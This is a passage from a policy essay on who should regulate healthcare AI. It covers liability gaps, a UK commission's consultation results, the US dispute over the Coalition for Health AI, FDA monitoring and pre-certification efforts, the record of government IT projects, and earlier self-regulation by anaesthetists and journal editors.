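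An injured patient also has trouble finding out who is legally responsible. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* lists unsettled questions in Britain, including what standard of care courts should expect from clinicians who use AI and whether insurance policies that do not mention AI cover it. An expert taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A patient must therefore sue a company, a hospital or a clinician. Each can blame the other two, and a voluntary code does not settle which of them pays.

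Formal safety rules would not settle it either, because a regulator can fine a manufacturer without compensating the patient. This fourth claim is really an argument for clearer liability law, which a government could pass without requiring any new tests before sale.

### What 761 people and organisations told the British commission

Britain's national commission into AI regulation asked for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026 and received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance, 61% thought clinical evidence requirements were too weak, and 65% wanted more monitoring of products in use. Browne Jacobson reports that between 77% and 88% of each group, from patients to industry,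 found liability law insufficient or saw significant gaps in it.

The groups agreed much less about the direction of reform. Of the industry respondents, 65% called the current rules too restrictive or somewhat restrictive, while 77% of the public respondents called them too loose or somewhat loose. Supporters of binding rules can point out that the people at risk want stricter rules and the people who would pay for them want looser ones. But one healthcare professional shared industry's complaint, telling the commission that the route into the NHS "creates unnecessary friction for safe, evidence-based innovation".

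Browne Jacobson summarises the findings as a call for significant reform but "not a complete overhaul". HTN's figures fit that summary poorly, since 35% of respondents asked for a complete overhaul and 34% for significant reform.

These percentages describe people who chose to answer a government consultation, and satisfied people seldom do. The bigger problem for those who favor binding rules is that the commission asked about rules that are already binding. Respondents were mostly unhappy with a law written for products that stay the same after sale, and someone unhappy with that law could want a tougher one, a faster regulator or more freedom for industry.

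### Hospitals and doctors want developers to answer for their tools

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In their comments, groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

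The AMA asked for oversight that matches each product's risk and protects patients while leaving room for innovation. On 29 October it followed with a framework for how different parties should share responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI (Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA says clear accountability would help innovation as well as patients. This fits its survey earlier in the year, in which doctors gave priority to liability rules.

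Hospitals and doctors have an obvious interest in developers accepting responsibility, because they then avoid it themselves. Their position has also been consistent. When the FDA asked in late 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, hospitals and medical groups supported monitoring but called it the manufacturers' job. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other organisations, replied on 1 December (AHA (2025)). According to the trade magazine 24x7, it suggested that manufacturers submit detailed plans for monitoring their devices after sale, which could make FDA clearance simpler. So the hospitals want developers to take on more duties, but they are not asking for a slower review before sale.

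Their claim about who is best equipped also conflicts with the view of hospital leaders like Tarun Kapoor that the users of AI should regulate it. Penda's experience suggests both views are partly right, since OpenAI could test its model's medical knowledge, but only people in the clinics could see how the tool failed in use.

A public body that answered the British consultation proposed a more sensible division of responsibility, in which each party would answer for what it can control. Manufacturers would make systems that are transparent, usable and robust in real clinics, hospitals would deploy them safely, and clinicians would remain accountable for their own judgement. A court would still have to decide which of the three failed, and that can be hard when a tired doctor signs a note containing a mistake the software made.

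### How industry can reply to the case for rules

The best reply is that the case for binding rules is not a reason to wait for them. A hospital that tests its AI tools now protects patients before any law passes, and a later law can still require less careful hospitals to do the same. Early testing also gives regulators an example to follow. There is still no agreed standard of acceptable performance for generative AI devices, and a law that set one today would probably set the wrong one.

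The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI developers and hospital systems, makes a version of this argument in its comments on the FDA paper. It wants the agency to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies rather than alone. It also warns that manufacturers will design products around category boundaries instead of actual risk if small differences in classification lead to very different duties. Makers of AI scribes and sepsis models may already be able to avoid device rules by rewording their claims.

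The Chamber is less convincing about tools that patients use. It urges the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier just because a patient uses it, and says the risk depends on whether safeguards stand between the output and a clinical decision. A chatbot that tells someone at home whether to go to hospital usually has no such safeguard, so the Chamber's own test would put many patient chatbots in a high-risk category. The Chamber does recognise in its letter that a chatbot can do harm by sending too many people to hospital as well as too few.

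The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), another industry group, asked the FDA to avoid "burdensome regulatory mandates" and to rely on partnerships between the agency, developers and healthcare organisations. In the same letter, the CTA conceded that there are few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative AI tools after deployment, and how. This weakens the case for leaving the matter to companies, since they did not need a regulator's permission to write such protocols.

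The two sides still disagree about whether voluntary action delays legislation. Roski and colleagues counted it as a benefit that good industry standards had made government action less urgent elsewhere. Supporters of binding rules see that as the danger, because if legislators believe a voluntary code has dealt with the problem, patients of companies that never signed it will wait longer for protection.

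### The dispute over the Coalition for Health AI

In the autumn of 2025, senior US health officials attacked CHAI because they feared that large companies would use the coalition to control who could sell medical AI, not because they worried that its standards would be too weak.

On 1 October, Politico reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not support the plan by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) for private organisations to vet AI tools. KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025) summarises the report, which named Microsoft, OpenAI, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health among the participants. "They don't speak for us," said Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, who warned that CHAI could become a cartel that start-ups would have to join to compete. CHAI's Brian Anderson answered that its 3,000 members included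 start-ups and smaller healthcare providers.

O'Neill and the FDA's Marty Makary made the argument in the Washington Examiner, comparing CHAI's role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. They argued that the Biden administration had gone beyond regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of their regulator, to "regulatory outsourcing", in which the government gives companies the regulator's job. They also objected that CHAI had Biden appointees on its board while the department was planning outside audits of AI developers, and CHAI was a leading candidate to do them. They promised that no non-profit, think tank or company would act as an implicitly government-backed regulator and that taxpayers would not fund assurance laboratories, but said CHAI was welcome to advise and educate.

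On 8 October, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised the article on X and wrote that CHAI must not be allowed to build a "regulatory cartel". Anderson wrote to members that week that "CHAI has no regulatory mission or role," according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review. Anderson planned to speak to O'Neill's office and said that CHAI's strategy agreed with the administration's AI plans and with the intent of the SANDBOX Act, a Senate bill that would ease restrictions on testing and deploying AI. That answer may have reassured the administration, but it would worry anyone who wants CHAI to hold companies to a demanding standard.

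By then the two sides agreed that CHAI was not legally a regulator. O'Neill said the aim had been to correct a perception that it was. This is hard to reconcile with the Washington Examiner article, which accused the previous administration of giving CHAI "the power to regulate". The article names no start-up that CHAI kept out of the market, and says only that large companies were "perhaps" looking to undercut new competitors.

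A private body can still control access to a market without legal power. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published joint recommendations on using AI. Hospitals take the Joint Commission seriously because accreditation helps qualify them to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes. According to Cohen, the Joint Commission has not said it will make the recommendations a condition of accreditation, but publishing them suggests it may be moving towards doing so. If they became a condition, hospitals would start asking their suppliers for proof of compliance, and a start-up could not ignore the standard.

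### How a strict standard can help large companies

A safety standard often costs a small company about as much as a large one, because both must run the same tests and write the same documents. Suppose compliance costs $400,000, and a company makes $20,000 a year in profit on each hospital contract. (These figures are invented to show the effect.)

A company with 1,000 contracts makes a profit of $20 million a year, and compliance costs $400,000, or 2% of that. A start-up with four contracts makes $80,000 a year, so the same work costs five years of profit. Investors may cover that cost if they expect rapid growth, but many start-ups will close or never begin.

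The large company may profit from the standard. If the standard drives away start-ups and the large company wins 20 contracts they would have won, the company earns back its $400,000 in a year and profits from then on. It therefore has a reason to support the standard even if the tests don't help patients.

Large companies can also choose requirements that they already meet. A rule that developers must test on data from five hospital systems costs little for a company that already supplies fifty. The rule may be good, but it would keep out a start-up with one hospital partner. An outsider can't tell from a rule's strictness whether the companies that wrote it wanted to protect patients or themselves. It is more useful to ask which failures the rule would catch, and whether a start-up could show at lower cost that its product avoids them.

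Both camps of critics can be right about the same standard. Companies that dominate a standards body have reason to require work that is expensive for newcomers, such as long documentation, and to leave out requirements that would embarrass themselves, such as publishing error rates. The resulting standard would be burdensome and still do little for safety.

This calculation also applies when the rule-maker is public. An FDA application has fixed costs too, and Zaid Al-Fagih makes the same complaint about Britain's public approval route. Large companies can also lobby a regulator. But a public regulator has to answer to elected politicians and the courts, which a private coalition mostly does not. O'Neill and Makary make that point about accountability, but they mainly proposed having fewer gatekeepers of any kind. Three months after their article, the FDA stopped enforcing device rules for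 many risk scores.

### Coleman's plan for monitoring under the FDA

Kev Coleman, a researcher at the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, wants the FDA to lead. He wrote the proposal with Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, which is a CHAI member. They note the fear that big technology companies would capture a private review process, and say that no organisation should fund a laboratory that tests its competitors' products. They also doubt that assurance laboratories could find enough experts or representative data, and think hospitals would have to pay.

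Coleman and Pencina start from what they call unpredictability, meaning that a device can give different outputs for identical inputs. Some software never does this, but a large language model often does because it picks each word partly by chance, and a model that keeps learning after release may give a different answer next month. Testing before sale can miss both problems. They would add monitoring only for unpredictable devices that pose a medium or high risk of harm to patients, and would leave other devices to the existing system for reporting injuries and malfunctions.

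One proposal includes two kinds of monitoring. The first, periodic revalidation, is for devices that keep learning from new data. The manufacturer would repeat the tests from the original FDA review to check whether the results still fall within acceptable limits, and would test less often while the device stayed stable. The second, performance monitoring, is for devices whose basic design makes their outputs vary. Hospitals would use their record systems to collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of declining accuracy.

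Hospitals using the same device would pool anonymous summaries in a shared registry. If one hospital's results were much worse than the others', the cause might be poor training or an unusual group of patients rather than the software. The registry would alert the manufacturer, the hospitals and, where appropriate, the FDA. It would be modeled on Sentinel, a network that the FDA launched in 2008 to look for side effects in records that insurers and hospitals keep on their own systems. Sentinel has detected bleeding risks from blood thinners, but it has also had failures.

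The FDA would lead by setting high-level goals, but coalitions of hospitals, manufacturers and technology suppliers would run the system day to day, and nobody would have to join. Coleman and Pencina have practical reasons for limiting the agency's role. The FDA has too few staff to review every AI device within its authority, and it can order a manufacturer to study a device after sale only in certain cases, such as when a failure would probably have serious health consequences. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said that monitoring AI after release is "not something the FDA can do on its own".

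Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join a registry of malfunctions voluntarily because they fear lawsuits. In American law, a device maker can sometimes avoid liability if it explained the risks and a clinician chose the device anyway. The two argue that this protection would not apply to complex AI whose risks a clinician cannot fully assess, so makers would want early warning of faults. But a patient's lawyer could also use the registry. Manufacturers that suspect their products are bad therefore have the most to fear from joining, even though patients most need those products monitored.

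The plan would also miss some problems. Repeating the original tests shows whether the software has changed, but not whether the patients have. Coleman and Pencina allow hospitals to add their own data, but hospitals would need to do this routinely to detect changes in their patients. A sepsis model that gives the same wrong score every time is also perfectly predictable by their definition. However, they count unrepresentative training data as a reason for closer monitoring, which would catch some of these models.

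The most serious limit is that the least predictable tools are mostly outside FDA review. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The plan's performance monitoring suits generative AI best, so it would currently have few regulated products to monitor. AI scribes could be included in the monitoring if their makers and hospitals agreed, but a hospital's record system can't collect the mistakes a chatbot makes in someone's home.

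### How industry can reply to the fear of gatekeepers

CHAI's reply that it is voluntary and has many small members is weak. A start-up can belong to a coalition without having much influence over what the coalition writes, and the standard is no longer voluntary in practice once hospitals demand compliance.

A stronger reply is that small hospitals suffer when nobody does the vetting for them. If 100 hospitals each vet the same algorithm at Cohen's prices, they spend $30 million to $50 million, much of it on duplicate work. Coleman and Pencina warn that repeating such checks nationwide could cost far more than developing the tool. Cohen wants more central evaluation and sharing of results, because otherwise patients will get well-tested AI only if they live near a large academic hospital. O'Neill and Makary removed government support for one way of sharing the work without providing another.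 Coleman and Pencina offer an alternative, but it relies on coalitions of much the same organisations that belong to CHAI.

Industry could reduce the danger of capture by publishing its tests, letting any company take them at cost and giving start-ups and patients real votes. It could not remove the danger, because a standard protects patients only if some products fail it, and some of those products will belong to small companies that can't afford to fix them.

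### Where the three sides disagree about the facts

Supporters of early industry action, supporters of binding rules and opponents of private gatekeepers part on three questions that evidence could help to answer:

1. Can government keep up with the technology? The device makers' association AdvaMed (2026) complains that the agency running Medicare has spent eight years asking for comments on digital medicine and has done little with them. Its complaint is mainly about access and coverage, though, not safety rules. O'Neill and Makary say the FDA gave its own staff an AI tool ahead of schedule and under budget, which shows that an agency can adopt software quickly but not that it can regulate it quickly. Supporters of binding rules need government to be fast enough, or at least able to become so.

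2. Do voluntary standards change what companies do? Those who want industry to act first think they do. Supporters of binding rules suspect that the companies that sign are mostly those that would have behaved well anyway. Opponents of private gatekeepers fear that the main change will be fewer small companies. Answering this means comparing companies before and after they adopt a standard, and with similar companies that never did.

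3. Does outside scrutiny work? If independent testers can find faults and force companies to respond, patients may need less protection from either regulators or industry bodies. Coleman and Pencina think that word of a tool's failures could cost a start-up enough contracts to destroy it. Supporters of binding rules doubt that bad news travels so reliably when most hospitals can't afford to look for faults. Outsiders also need access to data, and a public regulator can withhold it as well as a company can. Until 2019, one FDA programme kept many reports of problems with medical devices out of public view.

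## How well governments have adopted online systems

Governments' record with their own online services includes some very expensive failures and several services that millions of people use every month. The record is easy to check because official auditors publish what public projects cost and what they delivered. Supporters of industry leadership often argue that governments are too slow and clumsy with technology to make rules for AI, and they usually cite this record as evidence. Its implications for healthcare AI are less clear, since a regulator judges software that other people build.

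### Three expensive failures

England's National Programme for IT began in 2002 and aimed to give every NHS patient an electronic record by 2010. The Department of Health signed five ten-year regional contracts, worth about £5 billion in total, with Accenture, BT, Fujitsu and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC). CSC took over Accenture's contracts in 2007. The Department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 after a dispute over changes to the software. Fujitsu called the changes new requests and wanted more money, while the Department said the system would not be fit for purpose without most of them.

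The original contracts for care records systems covered 171 acute trusts, which run general hospitals. By March 2011 only 19 had received one, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records by then was not value for money. In London, the Department of Health dropped all 1,243 GP practices and about half the hospitals from the plans, but this saved only £73 million on a contract worth £1,021 million.

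The government announced in September 2011 that it would dismantle the programme. Some of the money had bought useful things, including a broadband network and a system for sharing X-rays. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* (2013) notes that the Department forecast lifetime benefits of £10.7 billion, slightly more than the costs. The Public Accounts Committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013) gives reasons to doubt that forecast. Two-thirds of the benefits had yet to appear by March 2012, and the £9.8 billion cost forecast left out some potentially large bills from CSC and Fujitsu.

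In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required online health insurance marketplaces by January 2014. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, ordered the two main systems for HealthCare.gov before it knew how many states or customers they would serve. Its commitments for them rose from $86 million in September 2011 to about $294 million in February 2014, according to *Healthcare.gov* (2014), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office. CMS also postponed a readiness review from March 2013 to September, weeks before the launch. It opened the site on 1 October without confirming that it met its performance requirements, and many people could not use it.

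The HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed 86 officials and contractors to find out why HealthCare.gov failed at launch. Its report, *HealthCare.gov*, concluded that the worst mistake was the lack of clear leadership. Officials had also spent so long on policy that they left too little time to build the site. The agency had mismanaged the project for years, but once the failure was public, staff and contractors agreed on what mattered most, worked as one team and dropped less important tasks. Within two months the site could handle heavy use.

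GOV.UK Verify fell far short of its forecasts. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built it so that people could prove their identity once and then use any online government service that required proof. Commercial providers such as Experian and Barclays did the checks. GDS had forecast 25 million users by 2020, but Verify had 3.6 million by February 2019, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019). Only 48% of attempts to confirm an identity succeeded, against a forecast of 90%, and the 48% excluded people who gave up partway. The programme and its predecessor had cost at least £154 million.

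Other departments had little reason to help. GDS expected 46 services to use Verify by March 2018, but a year later only 19 did, and at least 11 of those offered another way to log in. Over three financial years, only the tax authority paid its bills for using the system. Verify went through more than 20 reviews before the government decided in 2018 to stop funding it.

### Services that people use

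GDS had already succeeded at a simpler job. GOV.UK, the website it launched in 2012, replaced 1,882 separate government websites within three years, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). Unlike Verify, GOV.UK did not require departments to match each visitor to their records. Because the same organisation ran both projects within a few years of each other, it is hard to blame Verify's failure simply on its being a government project.

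Its replacement for Verify, One Login, is doing better. Verify had confirmed the identities of 10 million people by the end, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK One Login June 2023 update* (2023), and One Login was by then succeeding with 62% of users on its most popular service, though this may not be measured in the same way as Verify's 48%. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that 13.2 million people had proven their identity with One Login (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Electronic Government*, 2026). The rollout is still slow and costly. Biometric Update's *One Login 3 years from completion* reports that cost estimates rose from £305 million to £329 million before the government allocated another £115 million for 2025–26, and that One Login is not expected to cover all of central government until March 2028.

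The NHS App lets patients in England order repeat prescriptions, book appointments and see their records. By the end of July 2026 it had 42.2 million registrations, according to the NHS (2026), and 15.4 million people logged in that month and ordered 7.6 million repeat prescriptions. *Evaluating the national rollout of the NHS App in England* (Greaves, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) found that uptake was strong even before the pandemic, and that downloads quadrupled when the app began to offer proof of COVID-19 vaccination. Registrations were 25% lower at GP practices in the most deprived areas.

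Heavy use of the NHS App does not mean that it has fixed the administrative problems behind it, since an app can deliver an appointment letter sooner without correcting a wrong date in it. A poll for the King's Fund, a health think tank, found no significant difference between how users and non-users of the app rated NHS communication about appointments and test results. Digital Health News' *NHS App ‘not improving patients’ views on NHS admin’* (2026) also reports that 66% of patients and carers had at least one administrative problem in the past year.

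In Estonia, 99% of public services have an online option, according to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while 47% of British central government services and 45% of NHS services have no digital route. Estonia has had a national health record system since 2008 and electronic prescriptions since 2010. Patients can collect medicine from any pharmacy by showing an identity card. A larger country could not simply copy this approach, because Estonia has only about 1.3 million people and almost all of them already had an electronic identity.

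Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the US federal government left the building of electronic record systems to private companies and paid hospitals and doctors to use systems that met its requirements. It later cut Medicare payments to those that did not. About 9% of US general hospitals had at least a basic electronic record system in 2008, and about 84% did by 2015. Hospitals outside the scheme, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, adopted them much more slowly, which suggests that the money made a difference. The scheme cost more than $30 billion, and doctors often complained that the systems added to their work.

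### What separated success from failure

The worst contracts committed governments to a large system before anyone knew enough about it. The Department of Health promised CSC that at least 160 trusts in the North and Midlands would take its records system, then could not find enough. CSC had performed poorly, but the Department could not push for a good settlement because it had broken its own commitment. CMS had to pay its contractors' allowable costs whether or not they finished the work. It penalised its main contractor by withholding about $267,000, or 2% of the fees.

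Buying software well takes people who understand it, and governments struggle to hire them. In 2023 digital specialists made up 4% of UK civil servants, compared with 8% to 12% in industry, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023). By early 2025 the share in central government was about 6%, but half of the recruitment campaigns for these jobs failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019. Technical architects in government earned about £30,000 a year less than those in the private sector. Departments fill the gaps with contractors, who cost about three times as much as permanent staff and take their knowledge with them when they leave.

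Old systems make new services harder to build. In 2024 an estimated 28% of the UK central government's systems were outdated, and the police still used a criminal records database from 1974. A new website may hide old systems without replacing them. For example, people can apply for Pension Credit online, but caseworkers must retype their answers into several older systems.

Starting small helps only if somebody is prepared to act on a bad result. HealthCare.gov's developers worked in increments, a method new to CMS, but the public still got the whole site on one day. Verify, by contrast, began with a few services in 2014. Low take-up was visible by 2016, but GDS revised its plans and continued for two more years.

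Money and authority mattered at least as much as software. HITECH paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, while hospitals under the National Programme were expected to accept systems chosen by others. Estonia could build its health services on an identity system that people already had. Most other UK departments did not use the identity system Verify, which was optional for them.

### Where digital government stands in 2026

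According to the January 2025 review, the UK public sector was spending £26 billion a year on digital technology, about 30% less than comparable organisations. A quarter of the public bodies' leaders who answered the review's survey reported critical outages during 2024, and NHS England alone had 123. Reviewers rated only 9% of the government's major technology programmes as highly likely to succeed.

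The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology blamed problems with the UK government's digital services on weak incentives for leaders, fragmented organisations, poor measurement, uncompetitive pay and a preference for funding new projects over maintaining old ones. Most of these are management and budget problems that a government could change. The UK government has since merged its central digital, data and AI teams.

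*Rewiring the state* (2026), published in June by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, found that the government still had no detailed, measurable plan and said its claim of £45 billion in possible productivity gains was unsupported. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's AI incubator, told the committee that digital expertise was "far below industry". The committee also worried about dependence on a few suppliers. It wants the government to use a 2027 break clause in the US company Palantir's contract for the NHS's main data platform, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026).

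Recent projects have varied in success as widely as the old ones, and they suggest that public bodies can build reliable technology, though seldom quickly. National Savings & Investments, the state savings bank, began a digital overhaul in 2020 without the skills to carry it out and had little to show for it by February 2026, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026). Dunton (2026) reports in *Departments can learn from success of Bank of England tech programme* that the same committee praised the Bank of England's nine-year, £431 million renewal of its payments system.

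### Private companies in the same projects

These failures are weak evidence for putting industry in charge, because private companies did much of the work. Some of the world's largest IT companies failed to deliver records systems that English hospitals would accept. Commercial providers carried out Verify's identity checks, charging an average of more than £20 for each new user. Government shares the blame because it chose these suppliers and managed them badly, but the suppliers had also promised systems they could not deliver.

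American health IT companies have caused problems even with products they ran themselves. Under HITECH, hospitals could claim payments only for record systems that had passed a certification test. US prosecutors alleged that the software company eClinicalWorks passed part of its test by adding just the 16 drug codes the testers would use to its software, instead of building the required ability to look up any drug. The company paid $155 million in 2017 to settle this and other claims. Some suppliers and hospitals also made it hard to move patients' records to competitors. Congress banned this practice, known as information blocking, in 2016.

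The two sectors are hard to compare fairly because auditors publish the failures of public projects, while companies can usually keep theirs private. Nobody has audited private hospital software the way the National Audit Office audited Verify. Well-documented government failures therefore can't show that companies fail less often.

### Whether bad services imply bad regulation

The argument that governments will regulate healthcare AI badly because they have run digital services badly rests on an unstated assumption that whatever made the services bad would also make regulation bad.

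Some of these causes do not apply to regulation. The FDA can regulate a sepsis model without installing it in 171 hospital trusts, connecting it to a database from 1974 or persuading other departments to pay for it. The manufacturer builds the product and produces the evidence, while the regulator decides what evidence to demand, judges it and acts against those who break the rules. An agency that is bad at buying software could still notice that a company had tested its model at only one hospital.

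Expert shortages and slow decisions are problems for regulators as well as for government online systems. A regulator that can't hire people who understand language models will struggle to judge the evidence. It may also have to work with old law, which can limit it much as old software limits a department. Regulators' own records are better evidence of these problems than a failed government website.

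### Why the FDA's Pre-Certification pilot ended

In 2017 the FDA began testing whether it could assess software companies as well as individual products. Under the original idea, it might certify a company instead of clearing each of its devices before sale, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Q&A on Precertification Pilot Program for Software Developers*. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a later four-part design, in which the agency would appraise the company's quality and organisation, decide whether a product needed review before sale, shorten that review if it did, and check how the product performed in use.

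This was a serious attempt to respond to fast-changing software, and it offered careful companies a benefit. It was also close to what supporters of self-governance want, except that the FDA would decide which companies to trust.

The pilot ended in September 2022 without becoming a permanent programme. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes obstacles that were mostly legal:

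- The agency admitted only nine companies. A law on government paperwork requires White House approval before an agency makes identical requests for information to ten or more.
- It could formally try the method only on products using the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. Few of the nine companies' products qualified.
- Any special requirements it set for one of those products would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot.
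- It could not make participants hand over information that existing law did not already require.

The FDA concluded that the approach it had piloted was impractical under its current powers and that a new system would need legislation. Congress had passed the basic device law more than 40 years before the pilot began. Better staff and IT alone could not have solved this problem.

Besides the legal difficulties, the FDA struggled to turn the large amount of extra information that participants volunteered into a consistent method for comparing companies. Its reviewers also found that a medium-length summary of a company's appraisal raised more questions than it answered. They wanted either a plain statement that the company had passed or the full details. The pilot included too few devices to establish whether a well-run company reliably makes safe software, a question that anyone who proposes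 to trust companies based on their culture still has to answer.

### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA had more success with a narrower problem. A developer may want to retrain an AI model on data from new patients every few months, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan still need review.

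Suppose a company retrains its sepsis model every six months. Its plan might allow new training data from the same kinds of hospitals, and require each version to catch at least as many cases as the last without raising more false alarms. A version that failed would stay out of use. Extending the model to children would need a new application, because nobody had assessed that change.

The FDA proposed this approach in 2019, Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on AI devices in December 2024. Five and a half years is a long time in AI, but the agency solved a problem specific to this technology, and Congress acted within months of the Pre-Cert report. Britain is further behind, and its draft guidance on devices that change after release isn't due until December 2026.

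The MHRA has relied more on small trials, as a cautious software team would. In 2024 it started AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where it works through difficult questions with a few companies at a time before writing general rules. One exercise dealt with products' intended purpose, before the MHRA published its July 2026 guidance on scribes.

However, a sandbox is voluntary, like the Pre-Cert pilot, so companies that expect to look bad can stay away. A regulator may learn from it what evidence to ask for, but not how the rest of the market behaves. A sandbox also protects few patients until its lessons become rules that apply to companies outside it.

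### Who checks the products

Regulators compete with the rest of government for scarce specialists. In February 2025 the FDA dismissed some of its device reviewers, then tried to rehire many of them within days. The following month its parent department announced about 3,500 more job cuts at the agency. The department promised to spare reviewers, but reviewers also depend on colleagues who write policy and run the agency's systems.

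These shortages result partly from political choices. Device makers already pay fees that fund some of the FDA's reviews, so a government that wanted more reviewers could raise those fees instead of taxes. Small companies would need a discount, and the agency might become more dependent on the industry it regulates. But raising fees would be easier than rebuilding the NHS's computer systems.

Better pay alone would not be enough. The people who know most about how a language model fails in clinics may work for its developer or for a hospital that uses it, as Penda's staff did. A regulator needs enough expertise to question them and notice when they leave something out, but not enough to build the model itself.

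### What slow government leaves open

Regulators have been slow mainly when they needed new powers or wanted to add duties. They can move quickly when reducing duties, as the FDA did with risk scores in January 2026. A company that complains about slow regulation may be complaining about slow approval, slow protection or both. More reviewers would speed up approval, but protecting people who use chatbots at home may require new law.

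The record supports adopting safeguards before governments regulate. The FDA took five years to establish through Pre-Cert that it needed different powers, and a hospital could have tested several generations of sepsis models in that time.

Governments' mistakes with online systems do not mean that companies should decide how safe is safe enough. A developer may know better than any official how many sepsis cases its model will miss at a given threshold, but that knowledge does not settle how many missed cases are acceptable in return for fewer false alarms. Patients bear the consequences, so they have a claim to a say in that decision, through elected governments or in some other way. A government that once bought a bad records system is still responsible for representing them, though it may need to borrow engineers to do so.

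## Self-governance in medicine and other hazardous industries before AI

The case for industry leadership depends on voluntary standards changing what companies do. The standards for healthcare AI are too new to test this, but there are decades of evidence on older schemes. Anaesthetists, medical journal editors, hospital accreditors, chemical companies and nuclear plant operators all set safety rules without waiting for the state. Serious accidents became rarer under one of these schemes, but members of another cut their pollution no faster than non-members.

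### Anaesthetists and their insurers

A patient under anaesthetic who stops getting oxygen can suffer brain damage within minutes. In the early 1980s, some anaesthetists still left the room while a ventilator breathed for the patient, or looked up only every five minutes or so. A breathing tube placed in the oesophagus by mistake could go unnoticed until it was too late. Eichhorn (2020) recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* that anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts.

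Harvard's hospitals insured themselves, and their insurance body asked how many of these accidents were preventable. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) reports that its questions prompted a committee of anaesthetists to act. The committee wrote mandatory standards in 1985 and published them in 1986. That October the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted a national version, which required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the ventilator became disconnected.

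No regulator enforced these rules. The ASA deliberately called them "standards of care" instead of guidelines, so an anaesthetist who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient could expect to lose the lawsuit. In 1990 the ASA also told members that following the standards might help them negotiate cheaper insurance. Harvard's insurer, CRICO, later charged anaesthetists 35% less if they took part in simulation training and some shorter activities, according to PSQH's *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*.

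Eichhorn reviewed about a million operations on fairly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Anaesthesia alone caused 11 major accidents, and Eichhorn judged eight of them preventable. Only one of the 11 happened after the standards came in. Insurance premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement the standards caused, because there were only eleven accidents. If a quarter of the operations took place after the standards began, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no more than one accident in that period even if the standards made no difference. A later review of more patients found a more than fivefold fall, which is harder to attribute to chance.

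Even apart from luck, some of the fall in accidents would probably have happened without the standards. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin, were just coming into wider use in 1986, and the ASA did not require them until 1989. Eichhorn also says that most American anaesthetists were already doing much of what the standards required.

Eichhorn, who chaired the Harvard committee, argues that a randomised trial was never possible because accidents were too rare and leaving any patient unmonitored would have been unethical. Eichhorn treats the fall in premiums as a form of proof. Lower premiums are good evidence that insurers expected fewer or smaller claims, but we can't tell from them how much was due to the rule and how much to the new devices. The standards probably mattered most for the minority of anaesthetists who would otherwise have changed their habits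 late or not at all.

### Journals that refused unregistered trials

A drug company that runs five trials and publishes only the two that went well can make a weak drug look good. Registration makes this harder by putting each trial on a public list before anyone knows its result. The US government opened such a list, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and companies already had to register some of their trials. But in mid-2004 the pharmaceutical industry had registered only 66% of the trials it was required to, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*.

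That year the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several leading journals, announced that its journals would not publish a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 unless the researchers had registered it first. Trials already under way had until 13 September to register. Few companies could ignore the threat, because they need these journals to reach doctors.

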